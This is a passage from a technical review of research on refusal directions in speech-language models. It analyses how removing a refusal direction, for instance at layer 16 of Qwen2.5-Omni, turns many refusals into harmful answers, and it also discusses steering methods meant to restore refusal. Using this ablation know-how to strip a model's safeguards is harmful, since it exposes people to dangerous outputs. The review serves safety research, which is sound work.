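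Two further tests concern what the removal does at layer 16. In one, scalar rescue, Foo and Lee put the removed component back, which restored 95% of the lost margin. This test is fairly easy to pass, because putting the component back at the layer it came from almost recreates the original activation. The only difference comes from the earlier length correction, which would leave everything else about 5% too large if the component made up 30% of the activation's length. So the rescue mainly shows that the length correction isn't responsible for the effect.

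Adding the direction to harmless requests is more informative than removing it, because removal can stop a refusal by damaging the model. Adding it raised the margin by 7.24, about as much as removing it lowered the margin. Damage alone would be unlikely to push the model so strongly towards refusing a harmless request. The direction also probably encodes more than phrasing, since a change in phrasing would not normally cause a refusal.

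### The projector measurement and the last position

Foo and Lee took the backbone direction from the last position before the reply. At the projector, they instead averaged over the whole clip, which could hide a signal present in only part of it.

A five-second request encoded at 25 vectors per second produces 125 vectors, and a harmful word lasting 0.4 seconds takes up 10 of them. If those 10 vectors differ from harmless speech by one unit along some direction, the average over the clip differs by only 0.08 units. Another request will contain a different harmful word, which sounds different and may differ from harmless speech along another direction. Averaging over hundreds of clips therefore keeps mostly what the clips have in common, such as the rhythm of a template, and loses what made each request harmful.

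Foo and Lee accept this limitation. They say that their result applies to the directions and subspaces they tested, and that mechanisms in the audio pathway could still be distributed, tied to particular positions or nonlinear. Their result does make a simpler version of the front-end explanation unlikely, in which harmful speech of every kind carries the same marker through much of the clip, because an average would detect such a marker.

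The last position is also important for carrying information from audio. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) tested five models, including DeSTA2.5, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral, on written questions about a recording, such as whether the speaker was male or female. The study replaced the recording with silence, then restored activations at the text positions from a run with the real recording. In every model, restoring the last position recovered most of the probability of the correct answer. This is partly inevitable, because the model computes its next token from that position, so restoring it fully at the final layer recovers the answer completely. The same would be true of refusal, since a direction at the last position of a late enough layer has a direct route to $G$ that a direction at the projector lacks.

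To compare the projector and layer 16 on equal terms, researchers could average over the audio positions at layer 16, compute a direction from those averages and remove it only at those positions. If the effect were as small as at the projector, the choice of position would explain much of the large original effect. Researchers could also patch only the projector vectors that cover the harmful word, using alignment software to locate them, as Modica and colleagues did for spoken facts. That would show whether the word has to pass through those vectors for the model to refuse, but not whether the front end had classified it as harmful.

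A single direction at the projector might also do little because the model may not represent the meaning of the words in a usable form until later, which would favour the backbone explanation. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models trained on sentences that switch between spoken and written words. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens the activation already favours. In a model built on Llama 3.2, the first layers favoured speech tokens, the middle layers text tokens, and the last layers speech tokens again. For about 62% of spoken words, the matching written word was among the top ten candidates at some layer.

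If Qwen2.5-Omni works similarly, the projector's output might contain the sounds of a dangerous word without any feature shared by dangerous requests. The backbone would first recognise the word and only then respond to its meaning. However, the models that Sternberg and colleagues studied cut speech into discrete units, while Foo and Lee's models receive continuous vectors. Training also mattered, since the share of words recovered was 49% in a model trained on sentences that mixed speech and text, but about 4% in a similar model trained on both without mixing them in one sentence. Their result makes this account of the projector plausible, but confirming it would require running the same analysis on Qwen2.5-Omni.

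### How much of the layer-16 effect concerns refusal?

The effect at layer 16 is large, but the harmful and harmless requests differed in phrasing as well as in harmfulness. When Foo and Lee replaced the template harmless requests with natural ones, the effect fell from −7.10 to −1.79, so about three quarters of it depended on the choice of harmless requests. The templates may have added a difference in phrasing that also affects the first token, or the natural requests may resemble the harmful ones more closely, so the resulting direction captures less of what drives refusal.

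The smaller figure is still well over 100 times the effect of one direction at the projector. However, the projector effect was measured on the main set of requests and might also shrink with natural ones. The contrast between the two places probably holds for natural requests, but the claim that the layer-16 direction represents harm is much weaker.

Random directions are a weak control for this problem. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction meant to make the text model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 random directions, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. None of the random directions matched the sycophancy direction, but almost all of them were nearly perpendicular to it, with a typical absolute cosine similarity of 0.014, so the test covered a very narrow range of alternatives.

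For a stricter control, they rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the two members of some pairs. Four of the 320 directions built this way had a larger effect than the real one, so the real direction failed their test. Its effect was 4.23. The 95th percentile was 4.12 for the directions built from swapped pairs and 2.35 for the random directions, so a control that uses real examples is much harder to beat than one that uses random numbers.

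Foo and Lee's harmless-versus-harmless control is of this stricter kind. Across eight ways of splitting the harmless requests, the average absolute change in the margin was 0.47 and the largest was 1.89. Random directions produced smaller changes. The result was ambiguous under the rule Foo and Lee had set in advance for judging the control.

The maximum effect of a harmless-versus-harmless direction, 1.89, is small compared with the original effect of 7.10 but slightly larger than the 1.79 measured with natural harmless requests. The 1.89 and 1.79 come from different fits, so they don't establish that a harmless-versus-harmless direction has a larger effect than the refusal direction under the same conditions. The average of 0.47 is also a better guide to a typical split than the maximum. Still, the comparison shows how much the main result depends on the templates.

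The strict control can overlap with the real direction. In *SteerCheck*, all four directions that beat the real one had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it, so they were largely the same direction. One of Foo and Lee's splits could similarly have put most of the alarming-sounding harmless requests in one group, which would produce a direction that overlaps with refusal. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosine similarity between the control and the real direction. Here, that similarity would help show whether 1.89 reflects an unrelated disturbance or a weaker version of the same effect.

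Foo and Lee also tested requests from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, with unsafe counterparts. With one synthetic voice, removing the direction lowered the margin by 6.75 on the unsafe requests and 2.86 on the safe ones. With another, the figures were 7.58 and 2.93. The safe requests therefore lost about 40% as much margin as the unsafe ones, though they should have lost almost none if the direction represented only real harm. The direction may carry the model's tendency to refuse, which an alarming word can activate even in a harmless question.

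Foo and Lee interpret their results similarly, calling the direction "refusal-linked" without claiming that it is specific to harmfulness. The label fits both the effect of adding the direction and the XSTest results, but it does not rule out a contribution from phrasing.

### Why does layer 8 have so little effect?

At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but removing the layer-8 direction changes the margin by only −0.10. An auditor relying on a probe could therefore easily choose layer 8 for an intervention and find that it has little effect.

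The most mundane explanation is that the probe detects the templates, which the model does not have to use. This explanation may be incomplete, since removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, so some of what those layers carry does affect refusal.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Before a model can use spoken content in its reply, attention has to copy that content from the audio positions to the last position. Chen and colleagues found that restoring the text positions in Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio had almost no effect in the early layers, but that the effect rose sharply from around layer 18 of 32. Layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni is at nearly the same relative depth. If most of the content arrives around that depth, removing a direction from the last position at layer 8 would have little effect, because later attention heads would bring the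 same content in again.

This account is uncertain because the models differ and the tasks had nothing to do with refusal. In DeSTA2.5, the effect of restoring the text positions built up gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral it peaked earlier still, at least for emotion and the speaker's gender. If the arrival of audio content determines which layers matter for refusal, those layers should come earlier in Voxtral than in the Qwen models. Foo and Lee describe a middle-to-late band across all five models, which is some evidence against the account, but the band is too wide to settle the question.

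Self-repair may also contribute, and there is direct evidence of it for refusal in text models. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to search Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for features whose removal stops a refusal. Of the 110 features they identified in Llama, 77 were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features and left the inactive ones in place, the number of successful jailbreaks in Llama fell from about 600 to 372, out of 861 harmful requests. In Gemma it fell from about 280 to 103. They conclude that removing the active features caused some of the inactive ones to activate and restore refusal.

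The compensation may come from later neurons gradually changing their response, rather than from a backup system switching on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four text models judge whether a statement is true. One was Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size and family as Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone. In that model, two neurons carried about 55% of the effect on the verdict, and some later neurons normally pushed in the opposite direction. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from the two neurons, this opposition shrank and eventually became support.

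They call such later neurons counterweights. A counterweight's contribution changes roughly in proportion to the signal it opposes, so deleting the signal also removes the opposition. This looks like repair if you only compare the model before and after the deletion. Of the 81 later directions they tested across the four models, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the original signal.

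Both accounts could apply to refusal. A sparse autoencoder sets weak features to exactly zero, so a small, gradual change in activation can look like a feature switching on. Either way, the effects measured at layers 8 and 16 could both be underestimates. *The Hydra Effect* also reports that an attention layer's contribution was strongly related to later compensation in the middle layers but unrelated to it in early and late ones, so compensation is a less obvious explanation for an early layer.

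The joint removal at layers 8 to 15 doesn't separate these possibilities, because it both prevents intermediate layers from rewriting the direction and blocks content that reaches the last position in those layers. It also includes layer 15, whose direction may be close to the one at layer 16, which has a strong effect. Eight removals disturb a model more than one does, so the fair control would be to remove eight directions that each separate one set of harmless requests from another. Adding one layer at a time to the joint removal would show whether the effect builds up gradually or comes mostly from the last layer or two.

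#### How much does a removal remove?

Ahmad and colleagues raise a problem that affects every comparison between layers. Setting a component to zero doesn't remove a fixed share of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Let $p_H$ be the average position of harmful requests along the direction and $p_B$ the average position of harmless ones. On average, ablation moves a harmful request this far towards the harmless average:

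$$k = \frac{p_H}{p_H - p_B}$$

At $k = 1$, ablation moves the harmful request's activation exactly to the harmless average. If $p_H = 10$ and $p_B = 6$ at one layer, the two groups are 4 apart but ablation moves the harmful request by 10, so $k = 2.5$ and the activation ends up far beyond the harmless average. If $p_H = 10$ and $p_B = -10$ at another layer, $k = 0.5$ and the activation ends up halfway between the groups. With $p_H = 0.1$ and $p_B = -10$, $k$ is only 0.01, so ablation would leave harmful requests almost unchanged even though a probe would easily separate the groups.

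A difference in $k$ could easily account for the gap between layers 16 and 17, and could also contribute to the much larger gaps between layer 16, layer 8 and the projector. Dividing each effect by its $k$ would not reliably correct for this, because in the true-or-false experiments the later neurons' response was roughly linear only for $k$ between 0 and 1. The simplest remedy is to move harmful requests to the harmless average at every place, so that $k$ is always 1, and compare the results.

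#### Where the margin depends on a direction and where the model computes refusal

Even a perfectly matched set of removals would not show where the model computes refusal, and Foo and Lee don't claim to have found that. If attention heads in layers 10 to 14 detected the danger and wrote the result to the last position, removing that result at layer 16 would stop the refusal even if layer 16 had contributed nothing.

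To find the components that write the direction, a researcher would have to intervene on the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs before they join the residual stream. Measuring activations along the direction is not enough. Roh and colleagues found that activations in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 moved sharply along their refusal direction between layers 20 and 26. In Qwen2.5-Omni, those layers come after the ones where Foo and Lee's removals had such large effects, so the model may be amplifying a signal there that it formed earlier.

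Layer 16 of 28 is within the range of depths that Arditi and colleagues found in text models. Across their 13 models, the most effective direction came from a layer between about a quarter and about three quarters of the way through. It was layer 17 of 32 in Qwen 7B and layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. Any middle layer would fall within that range, so the match is only weak support for a shared mechanism.

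### The five models and their written replies

In all five models, the largest effects were in the middle-to-late part of the backbone, and the interface directions had little effect. But only three of the models passed a baseline safety check, which tests how well a model refuses harmful requests before any intervention. A fall in the first-token margin $G$ is hard to interpret in a model that often answers such requests anyway. If $G$ drops from −1 to −7, for example, the model leaned towards compliance both before and after the intervention. The agreement across the five models is therefore better evidence about the first-token margin than about refusal.

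Even among models that refuse, similar shifts in the margin affected the full replies very differently. The removal turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. Foo and Lee scored all of these replies with the same classifier, from the HarmBench safety test, so a change of classifier doesn't explain the difference.

The starting margin might matter. If one model starts at a margin of 7 and another at 12, a drop of 7 leaves the first at 0, with no preference between refusing and complying, and the second at 5, still strongly favouring refusal. A low margin also doesn't guarantee a harmful reply, because a model can begin agreeably and then refuse in its second sentence, or give a reply too vague to count as harmful. Foo and Lee checked the margin against labelled replies only in Qwen2.5-Omni, using Claude Opus 4.8 to label replies generated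 without ablation and the HarmBench classifier to label those generated with it. The lists of opening words used to calculate the margin may suit the other models less well.

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 both use Llama 3.1, so refusal may be harder to disable at a single layer of their backbone. A LessWrong post, *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, describes a test of the 8-billion-parameter text version. Removing the layer-12 direction at every layer stopped the model from refusing 97 of 100 harmful requests. Removing each layer's own direction had the same result. Leaving layer 12 alone and removing the directions at the other 31 layers eliminated 98 refusals, although layer 12 had been the most effective layer on its own.

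The post concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because removing the direction at layer 13 also deletes most of what layer 12 added. It does show that removing the direction throughout the network can eliminate nearly all of the Llama backbone's refusals. The post counted refusals by searching for keywords, while Foo and Lee counted harmful answers, so 97% and 10% aren't directly comparable. Removing the directions at every layer in Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, and scoring the replies with the HarmBench classifier, would show whether their low figures come from the limits of a single-layer intervention or from something about speech.

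What it means for refusal to be inherited also depends on how developers trained the five models. Ultravox's repository and *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) both describe training that updates only the projector and leaves the backbone unchanged. Any refusal mechanism inside these two backbones must therefore come from text training, whatever an ablation finds. It remains open whether the front end also adds its own warning signal or only delivers the request in a form that the backbone can recognise.

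Ultravox's training objective makes it more likely that the adapter simply conveys the words of a request to the text backbone. Fixie AI, Ultravox's developer, trained the adapter of a larger model in the same release to make the speech-language model's output scores match those of the text backbone. If the backbone would refuse a written request, this training rewards an adapter that leads it to refuse the spoken version too. The adapter could do this by conveying the words accurately, without learning to recognise harm.

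It is less certain that Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni inherited refusal from their text backbones. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) describes five stages of training. The language model stays frozen while the adaptor and encoder learn to work with it, but later stages fine-tune the whole model, including on spoken conversation. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also describes training on conversations in text, audio, images and mixtures of these. An effect at layer 16 could therefore reflect something the backbone learned from audio. However, Foo and Lee found that a direction computed from the text backbone alone also worked in the full Qwen2.5-Omni, so at least part of what they removed was probably there before the model learned to process speech.

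## Do speech and text use the same refusal direction?

Foo and Lee computed two refusal directions at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, one from spoken requests and one from the same requests as text. For the text version, they fed typed tokens to the backbone, bypassing the audio front end. They then swapped the directions, removing the text direction while the model processed speech and the speech direction while it processed text. They also ran a test with reworded spoken requests.

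| Test at layer 16 | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the text direction during speech | 0.99 of the speech direction's effect |
| Remove the speech direction during text | 0.73 of the text direction's effect |
| Compare the two directions | Cosine similarity of 0.76 |
| Remove the direction during reworded speech | 0.75 of the effect with the original wording |

The text direction lowers the refusal margin on speech almost exactly as much as the speech direction does, although no audio went into computing it. This is good evidence that refusals of spoken and typed requests depend on something in common. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and Foo and Lee give no confidence intervals for the two transfer figures. The template phrasing of the harmless requests may also have shaped both directions.

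The backbone in these tests appears to be the one inside Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba had already trained on speech. If so, the swap compares speech and text inputs to the same network, and can't show on its own that the direction existed before the speech training. A better test of that would be to compute the direction in the original text-only Qwen2.5-7B and remove it from Qwen2.5-Omni.

### How two different directions can have almost the same effect

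A cosine similarity of 0.76 means the directions are about 40 degrees apart. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular, so these two are closely related but not identical. They can still have similar effects, because a direction influences the margin only through the parts that later layers respond to.

In text models, Cheng and colleagues zeroed up to 85–96% of the entries in refusal steering vectors and kept most of the steering effect. Vectors from different training methods also shared a small set of important entries. Two directions could therefore differ in most of their entries and still match in the ones that affect refusal.

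In a simplified example, an activation has three numbers. The first matters for refusal in both speech and text, the second differs between harmful and harmless requests only in speech, and the third differs only in text. The speech direction is (0.87, 0.49, 0) and the text direction is (0.87, 0, 0.49), so their cosine similarity is 0.76. Later layers use only the first number. The table shows how much each removal of a direction lowers that number, leaving out the length correction.

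| Harmful spoken activation | Direction removed | Fall in the first number |
|---|---|---|
| (8.7, 4.9, 0) | Speech | 8.7 |
| (8.7, 4.9, 0) | Text | 6.6 |
| (8.7, 4.9, 4.9) | Speech | 8.7 |
| (8.7, 4.9, 4.9) | Text | 8.7 |

With the activation (8.7, 4.9, 0), ablating the text direction has 76% of the effect of ablating the speech direction. With (8.7, 4.9, 4.9), the two effects are equal. The third number, 4.9, could be present in all speech, harmful or not, and has no influence on refusal in this example. But it increases the activation's component along the text direction, so ablating that direction removes more, including more of the first number. A transfer figure close to 1 can therefore come partly from a constant unrelated to harm.

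The same reasoning applies to both of Foo and Lee's figures together. Assume that the margin responds linearly, in the same way for speech and text, and that harmless requests sit at zero. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be how much the margin falls for each unit removed along the speech and text directions, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Then the transfer fractions are

$$F_{\text{text}\to\text{speech}} = \cos\theta\,\frac{g_t}{g_s}, \qquad F_{\text{speech}\to\text{text}} = \cos\theta\,\frac{g_s}{g_t}$$

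Their product should be $\cos^2\theta$, or 0.58. Foo and Lee's figures multiply to 0.72, so at least one assumption must be wrong. A constant offset like the one in the example or a nonlinear response could explain the excess.

The formula would also produce the asymmetry between 0.99 and 0.73 if the text direction were about 16% more effective per unit than the speech direction, perhaps because the speech direction includes acoustic differences that don't affect the reply.

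Another possibility is that the margin had little further to fall. Removing the speech direction lowered the average from 6.85 to −0.25, where the model slightly favours compliance. If this removed most of the tendency to refuse, a somewhat better or worse direction would make little difference. The margin could still go lower, however, since removing the direction at layer 17 reduced it by a further two units.

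### An internal transcript

Every clip in Foo and Lee's main set is a synthetic voice reading a written request word for word. The model may recognise the words, represent them in the backbone much as it represents typed words, and respond to that internal transcript. If so, a refusal direction derived from text would work on speech because the two inputs have nearly the same representation by layer 16. This is plausible because Sternberg and colleagues detected written words in the middle layers of speech models.

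The paraphrase test checks whether the effect depends on particular words. Foo and Lee reworded the requests and kept only those that a separate judging step rated at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the intent and that had less than 30% overlap in distinct tokens with the original. This left 47 requests, and they computed the direction from the other 541 pairs. Removing it had 75% as much effect on the reworded requests as on their original wording, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 84%. Random directions changed the margin by only about 0.045.

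The direction does not depend only on exact wording, since about three quarters of its effect remains when the requests are reworded. The missing quarter is harder to interpret because the comparison uses two sets of clips. If the model refused the reworded requests less firmly to begin with, there was less refusal to remove. Rewording also can't rule out that the model relies on an internal transcript, since it can transcribe the new words just as easily.

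If the model turned speech into an internal transcript, the shared direction would still be real, but it would not cover dangers that only the voice reveals, as when a child asks how to use a power drill. Researchers could look for refusals that depend on the voice by recording the same requests in an adult's and a child's voice, selecting those the model refuses only from the child, and removing the refusal direction found with written requests. If the model still refused, those refusals would depend on something outside that direction. Foo and Lee list audio mechanisms that don't go through a transcript among the main things left to test.

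The overlap may also vary between models. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on harmless samples, either as audio or as transcripts. Both kinds of training weakened the refusal signal in the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, but training on transcripts preserved it in Audio Flamingo 3. They attribute the difference to the models' front ends. They argue that speech and text occupy overlapping regions of the backbone's input space in Qwen2.5-Omni, whereas Audio Flamingo 3's projector puts speech far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse.

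If they are right, Foo and Lee ran their transfer tests on the model where transfer was most likely to succeed. If repeating the tests on Audio Flamingo 3, which has the same backbone, showed less transfer, that would point to the front end or differences in later training as the cause.

### Direction, strength and baseline

Even if speech and text share exactly the same refusal direction, a model may treat them differently. The direction's strength, which is the distance along it between the averages for harmful and harmless requests, may be smaller for speech. Or speech may have a different baseline, with every spoken request, harmful or harmless, shifted along the direction by the same amount.

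Suppose that a model refuses whenever an activation's position along the shared direction is above 5.

| Input | Harmless average | Harmful average | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 10 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| Speech, less strength | 0 | 4 | Answers both |
| Speech, baseline shifted away from refusal | −6 | 4 | Answers both |
| Speech, baseline shifted towards refusal | 6 | 16 | Refuses both |

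In this example, a weaker signal and a baseline shifted away from refusal lead to the same harmful answers, but they need different fixes. Adding 6 to every spoken activation fully corrects the shifted baseline. If the signal is weaker, adding 6 raises the average to 6 for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones, so the model refuses harmless requests too.

Foo and Lee's transfer tests give evidence about the direction of the refusal signal, but not its strength. Foo and Lee divide the effect of a swapped direction by the effect of the original direction on the same kind of input. This cancels out any difference in strength between speech and text, so their figures would be much the same if the signal were half as strong in speech.

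Refusal rates give some indirect evidence about strength and baseline. Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni refuse plain harmful requests about equally often in speech and text, so any difference in strength or baseline must be too small to make these models answer many requests they would otherwise refuse. But if harmful requests averaged 10 along the refusal direction and a model refused anything above 5, the signal could be a third weaker in speech without noticeably lowering the refusal rate. The weaker signal would noticeably affect refusals only if something else, such as a jailbreak, had also weakened refusal.

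### Is the signal weaker outside text?

In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a refusal direction shared by several kinds of input, but the signal along it weakened as the model processed the input. They studied omni-modal models using AdvBench-Omni, a dataset they built to separate a request's meaning from its form of input. Without that separation, a difference between spoken and typed requests could arise simply because the spoken ones were more harmful.

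In the middle layers, the refusal vector became shorter, a change called mid-layer dissolution. If the vector is the unscaled difference between the harmful and harmless averages, a shorter vector means the two averages are closer together. The direction may still be correct, but the model has less of a difference to act on. Foo and Lee scale their directions to length 1, so their method would not directly reveal this change.

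Wang and colleagues also extracted a "golden refusal vector" using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find what a set of vectors has in common. In its usual form, the researcher puts one refusal vector for each kind of input into the rows of a matrix $M$ and factors it:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The first column of $V$ is the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of $c$, that share is $(1+c)/2$. With Foo and Lee's 0.76, the common direction would account for 88% and have a cosine similarity of 0.94 with each vector. The method produces a direction even from two unrelated vectors, but the share would then be only 50%. The size of the share is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the fact that the method found a direction.

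The researchers used this vector in OmniSteer, a method that adds small trained modules (adapters) to decide how strongly to steer each input. OmniSteer raised the refusal rate on harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% while preserving the models' general abilities. The tests included spoken requests, but we can't tell from the overall figure how much refusal improved on speech alone, because it also covers other kinds of input.

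The gain is also weaker evidence for a shared direction than it may seem, because the adapters could have learned to recognise harmful inputs themselves, with the vector only triggering the refusal. Many different vectors can trigger refusals in text models. Foo and Lee's removal test is more direct evidence, because removing the text direction weakened a tendency to refuse that the speech itself had produced.

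### Does speech shift the baseline?

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) focus on a shift common to all non-text inputs. They compared a text-aligned refusal direction with the direction of the drift caused by a change of modality. The more an input drifted, the less clearly harmful and harmless inputs separated along the refusal direction, and the more often attacks succeeded.

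This correlation could arise because harder inputs happen to drift more. To test whether drift is a cause, Guo and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the estimated drift during processing. The separation returned and the models became safer, which supports the view that drift is a cause. Later layers also recovered some ability to recognise harmful inputs. The researchers' method, ReGap, uses this recovery to set how strongly to correct each input and needs no further training.

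A shift in baseline at one layer could weaken the separation between harmful and harmless activations at the next. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, but layers in these models typically rescale an activation before using it. If harmful and harmless activations differ by 4 and have a length of about 10, a shift that doubles their length to 20 halves the difference that remains after rescaling. This might partly explain the mid-layer dissolution that Wang and colleagues report, though the shift would have to be large compared with the original activation.

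Guo and colleagues included audio in their evaluation, using AudioJailBench for safety and MMAU for general audio understanding. But their explanation covers non-text inputs as a group, so it doesn't establish that speech drifts as far as images do. Speech may well drift less, because it usually contains the same words as a typed request.

#### A comparison with images and video

The clearest demonstration of a shifted baseline comes from images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) studied the same question for images and video, but not audio. It computed refusal directions from text alone and used them to steer models that were captioning safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over to some extent. At some layers, it also caused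 many mistaken refusals. With steering at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of safe pictures.

The researchers traced these mistakes to a component that all images shared. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe pictures extended strongly along the refusal direction. The steering rule multiplied whatever it found there:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot r)\,r$$

Suppose a safe picture has a projection of 6, an unsafe one has a projection of 8, and refusal begins at 10. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule doubles both values, to 12 and 16, and the model refuses both pictures. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared component by averaging activations for randomly coloured images, which have no safety-related content, and subtracted it before measuring the projection. If the projection of that average were 7, the safe picture would be at −1 and the unsafe one at 1. Their full method, MARS, steers only when the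 centred value is positive, so it would not steer the safe picture.

Leaving out the subtraction shows how much it contributes. The table gives the percentage of pictures each model refused under MARS.

| Model | Safe, with subtraction | Safe, without | Unsafe, with subtraction | Unsafe, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| Molmo2 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

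Steering without subtracting the shared component makes Molmo2 refuse nearly everything. In Gemma 3, the subtraction matters much less for safe pictures, even though the shared component was especially prominent there. These refusal rates are more convincing than the paper's geometric measure, which compares average cosine similarities. A large shared component makes activations longer and can bring their cosine similarities closer together, so removing it can improve that measure without changing the distance between safe and unsafe pictures.

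An input's position along the refusal direction also doesn't by itself determine whether a model refuses. Without steering, the five models in the main test refused only 0.2% to 22.9% of unsafe images, even though images were shifted far along the refusal direction in at least one of them. The backbone may have a different refusal threshold for images, or later layers may compensate for the shift. In either case, the shift does the most harm when a steering method treats it as evidence of danger.

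MARS also raised the refusal rate for unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. It did not preserve general ability in every model. For example, Qwen3.5's score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The text direction therefore helps with other kinds of input, but how much depends heavily on the model.

*SARSteer*, a steering method for speech-language models, is based on the finding that text-based steering fails on audio because the activations are distributed differently. This hints at a similar problem in audio, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Foo and Lee, because removing a direction can work despite an offset. An offset can even make the removal look more effective, as the example with three numbers showed. But it can also make a steering method fail if the method uses the projection to decide when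 to act.

Applying the MARS correction to speech would require an audio equivalent of a randomly coloured image. Silence or noise would capture what recordings have in common but miss what is specific to speech, while harmless sentences would add their own topics and phrasing. Foo and Lee's data contain the same requests in text and speech, so researchers could avoid this choice. They could measure the average positions of harmful text, harmless text, harmful speech and harmless speech along one direction at layer 16. Comparing the two harmless averages would show any shift in baseline, and comparing the gap between harmful and harmless requests in each form would show whether the signal is weaker in speech.

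## Do harmful and harmless spoken requests separate inside the model, and can that be used to steer it?

Most of the experiments so far removed a direction to stop a model from refusing. A developer whose voice assistant answers harmful requests needs to make it refuse them, and the obvious method is to compute a vector from harmful and harmless speech and add it to the model's activations as it runs. Lin, Li and colleagues tested two such vectors in *SARSteer* (ICML 2026), and both made Qwen2-Audio answer far more harmful requests. The researchers attribute this to the way speech activations cluster, and conclude that speech is unsuitable for computing steering vectors. That explanation is doubtful, partly because one of the two vectors points away from refusal.

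### How the clusters look

Lin and colleagues started with 350 harmful questions from Figstep, a safety test for models that process images. A language model rewrote each one as a harmless question in similar words. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became a question about obtaining an official one. A speech synthesiser read out both versions, and the speech-language model received each recording with a typed instruction to give detailed steps.

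They plotted Qwen2-Audio's activations with t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close together. Typed harmful and harmless questions overlap in an early layer and separate in a middle one, while spoken harmful and harmless questions form separate clusters at every layer. They think steering works on text because the two groups share a region through which an activation can move from one to the other, and fails on speech because there is no such region.

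An earlier study of the same model, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), found nearly the opposite. It also used Figstep questions and harmless rewrites, but plotted only the last layer. Harmful and harmless typed questions were clearly separated, while spoken ones were much closer together. In the older Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless spoken questions were mixed together. That model also gave harmful answers in 56.7% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for Qwen2-Audio. Yang and colleagues therefore treat separation as a sign of working safety training, whereas Lin and colleagues treat it as an obstacle.

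The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Clusters in the last layer, just before the reply, may divide questions the model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. Clusters in an early layer more likely reflect the input itself. They can't match the model's decision very closely, because Qwen2-Audio answered about half of the harmful spoken questions in Lin and colleagues' tests. The two studies also used different synthesisers and rewrites.

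### What t-SNE can and can't show

Some of the disagreement may come from t-SNE itself. The method first converts distances into neighbour probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between activations $i$ and $j$, then

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

The method adjusts each point's scale $\sigma_i$ so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then searches for an arrangement of dots on the page whose neighbour probabilities are similar to those of the original points.

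Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the plot doesn't change. Suppose activations are 1 apart within a group and 2 apart between groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 104, or distances of 10.05 and 10.20. Activations in different groups are now only 1.5% farther apart than those in the same group, instead of twice as far apart, but the t-SNE plot is the same.

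Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly separated data and data with almost no separation can produce the same sharply clustered plot. Earlier proofs had established that well-separated groups of a suitable shape do appear as clusters. The clusters in the speech plots could therefore reflect either a wide or a tiny gap between harmful and harmless requests.

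Overlap in a t-SNE plot isn't conclusive either. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real datasets in which t-SNE hides clusters that exist. Harmful and harmless typed questions could therefore be perfectly separable in the early layers of Qwen2-Audio even though their dots overlap. A linear probe tested on new questions would be a better check for both typed and spoken input.

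Lin and colleagues support their plots with a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each harmful question has a harmless partner, and CKA measures whether harmful questions with similar activations have partners that are also similar to one another. The linear version is

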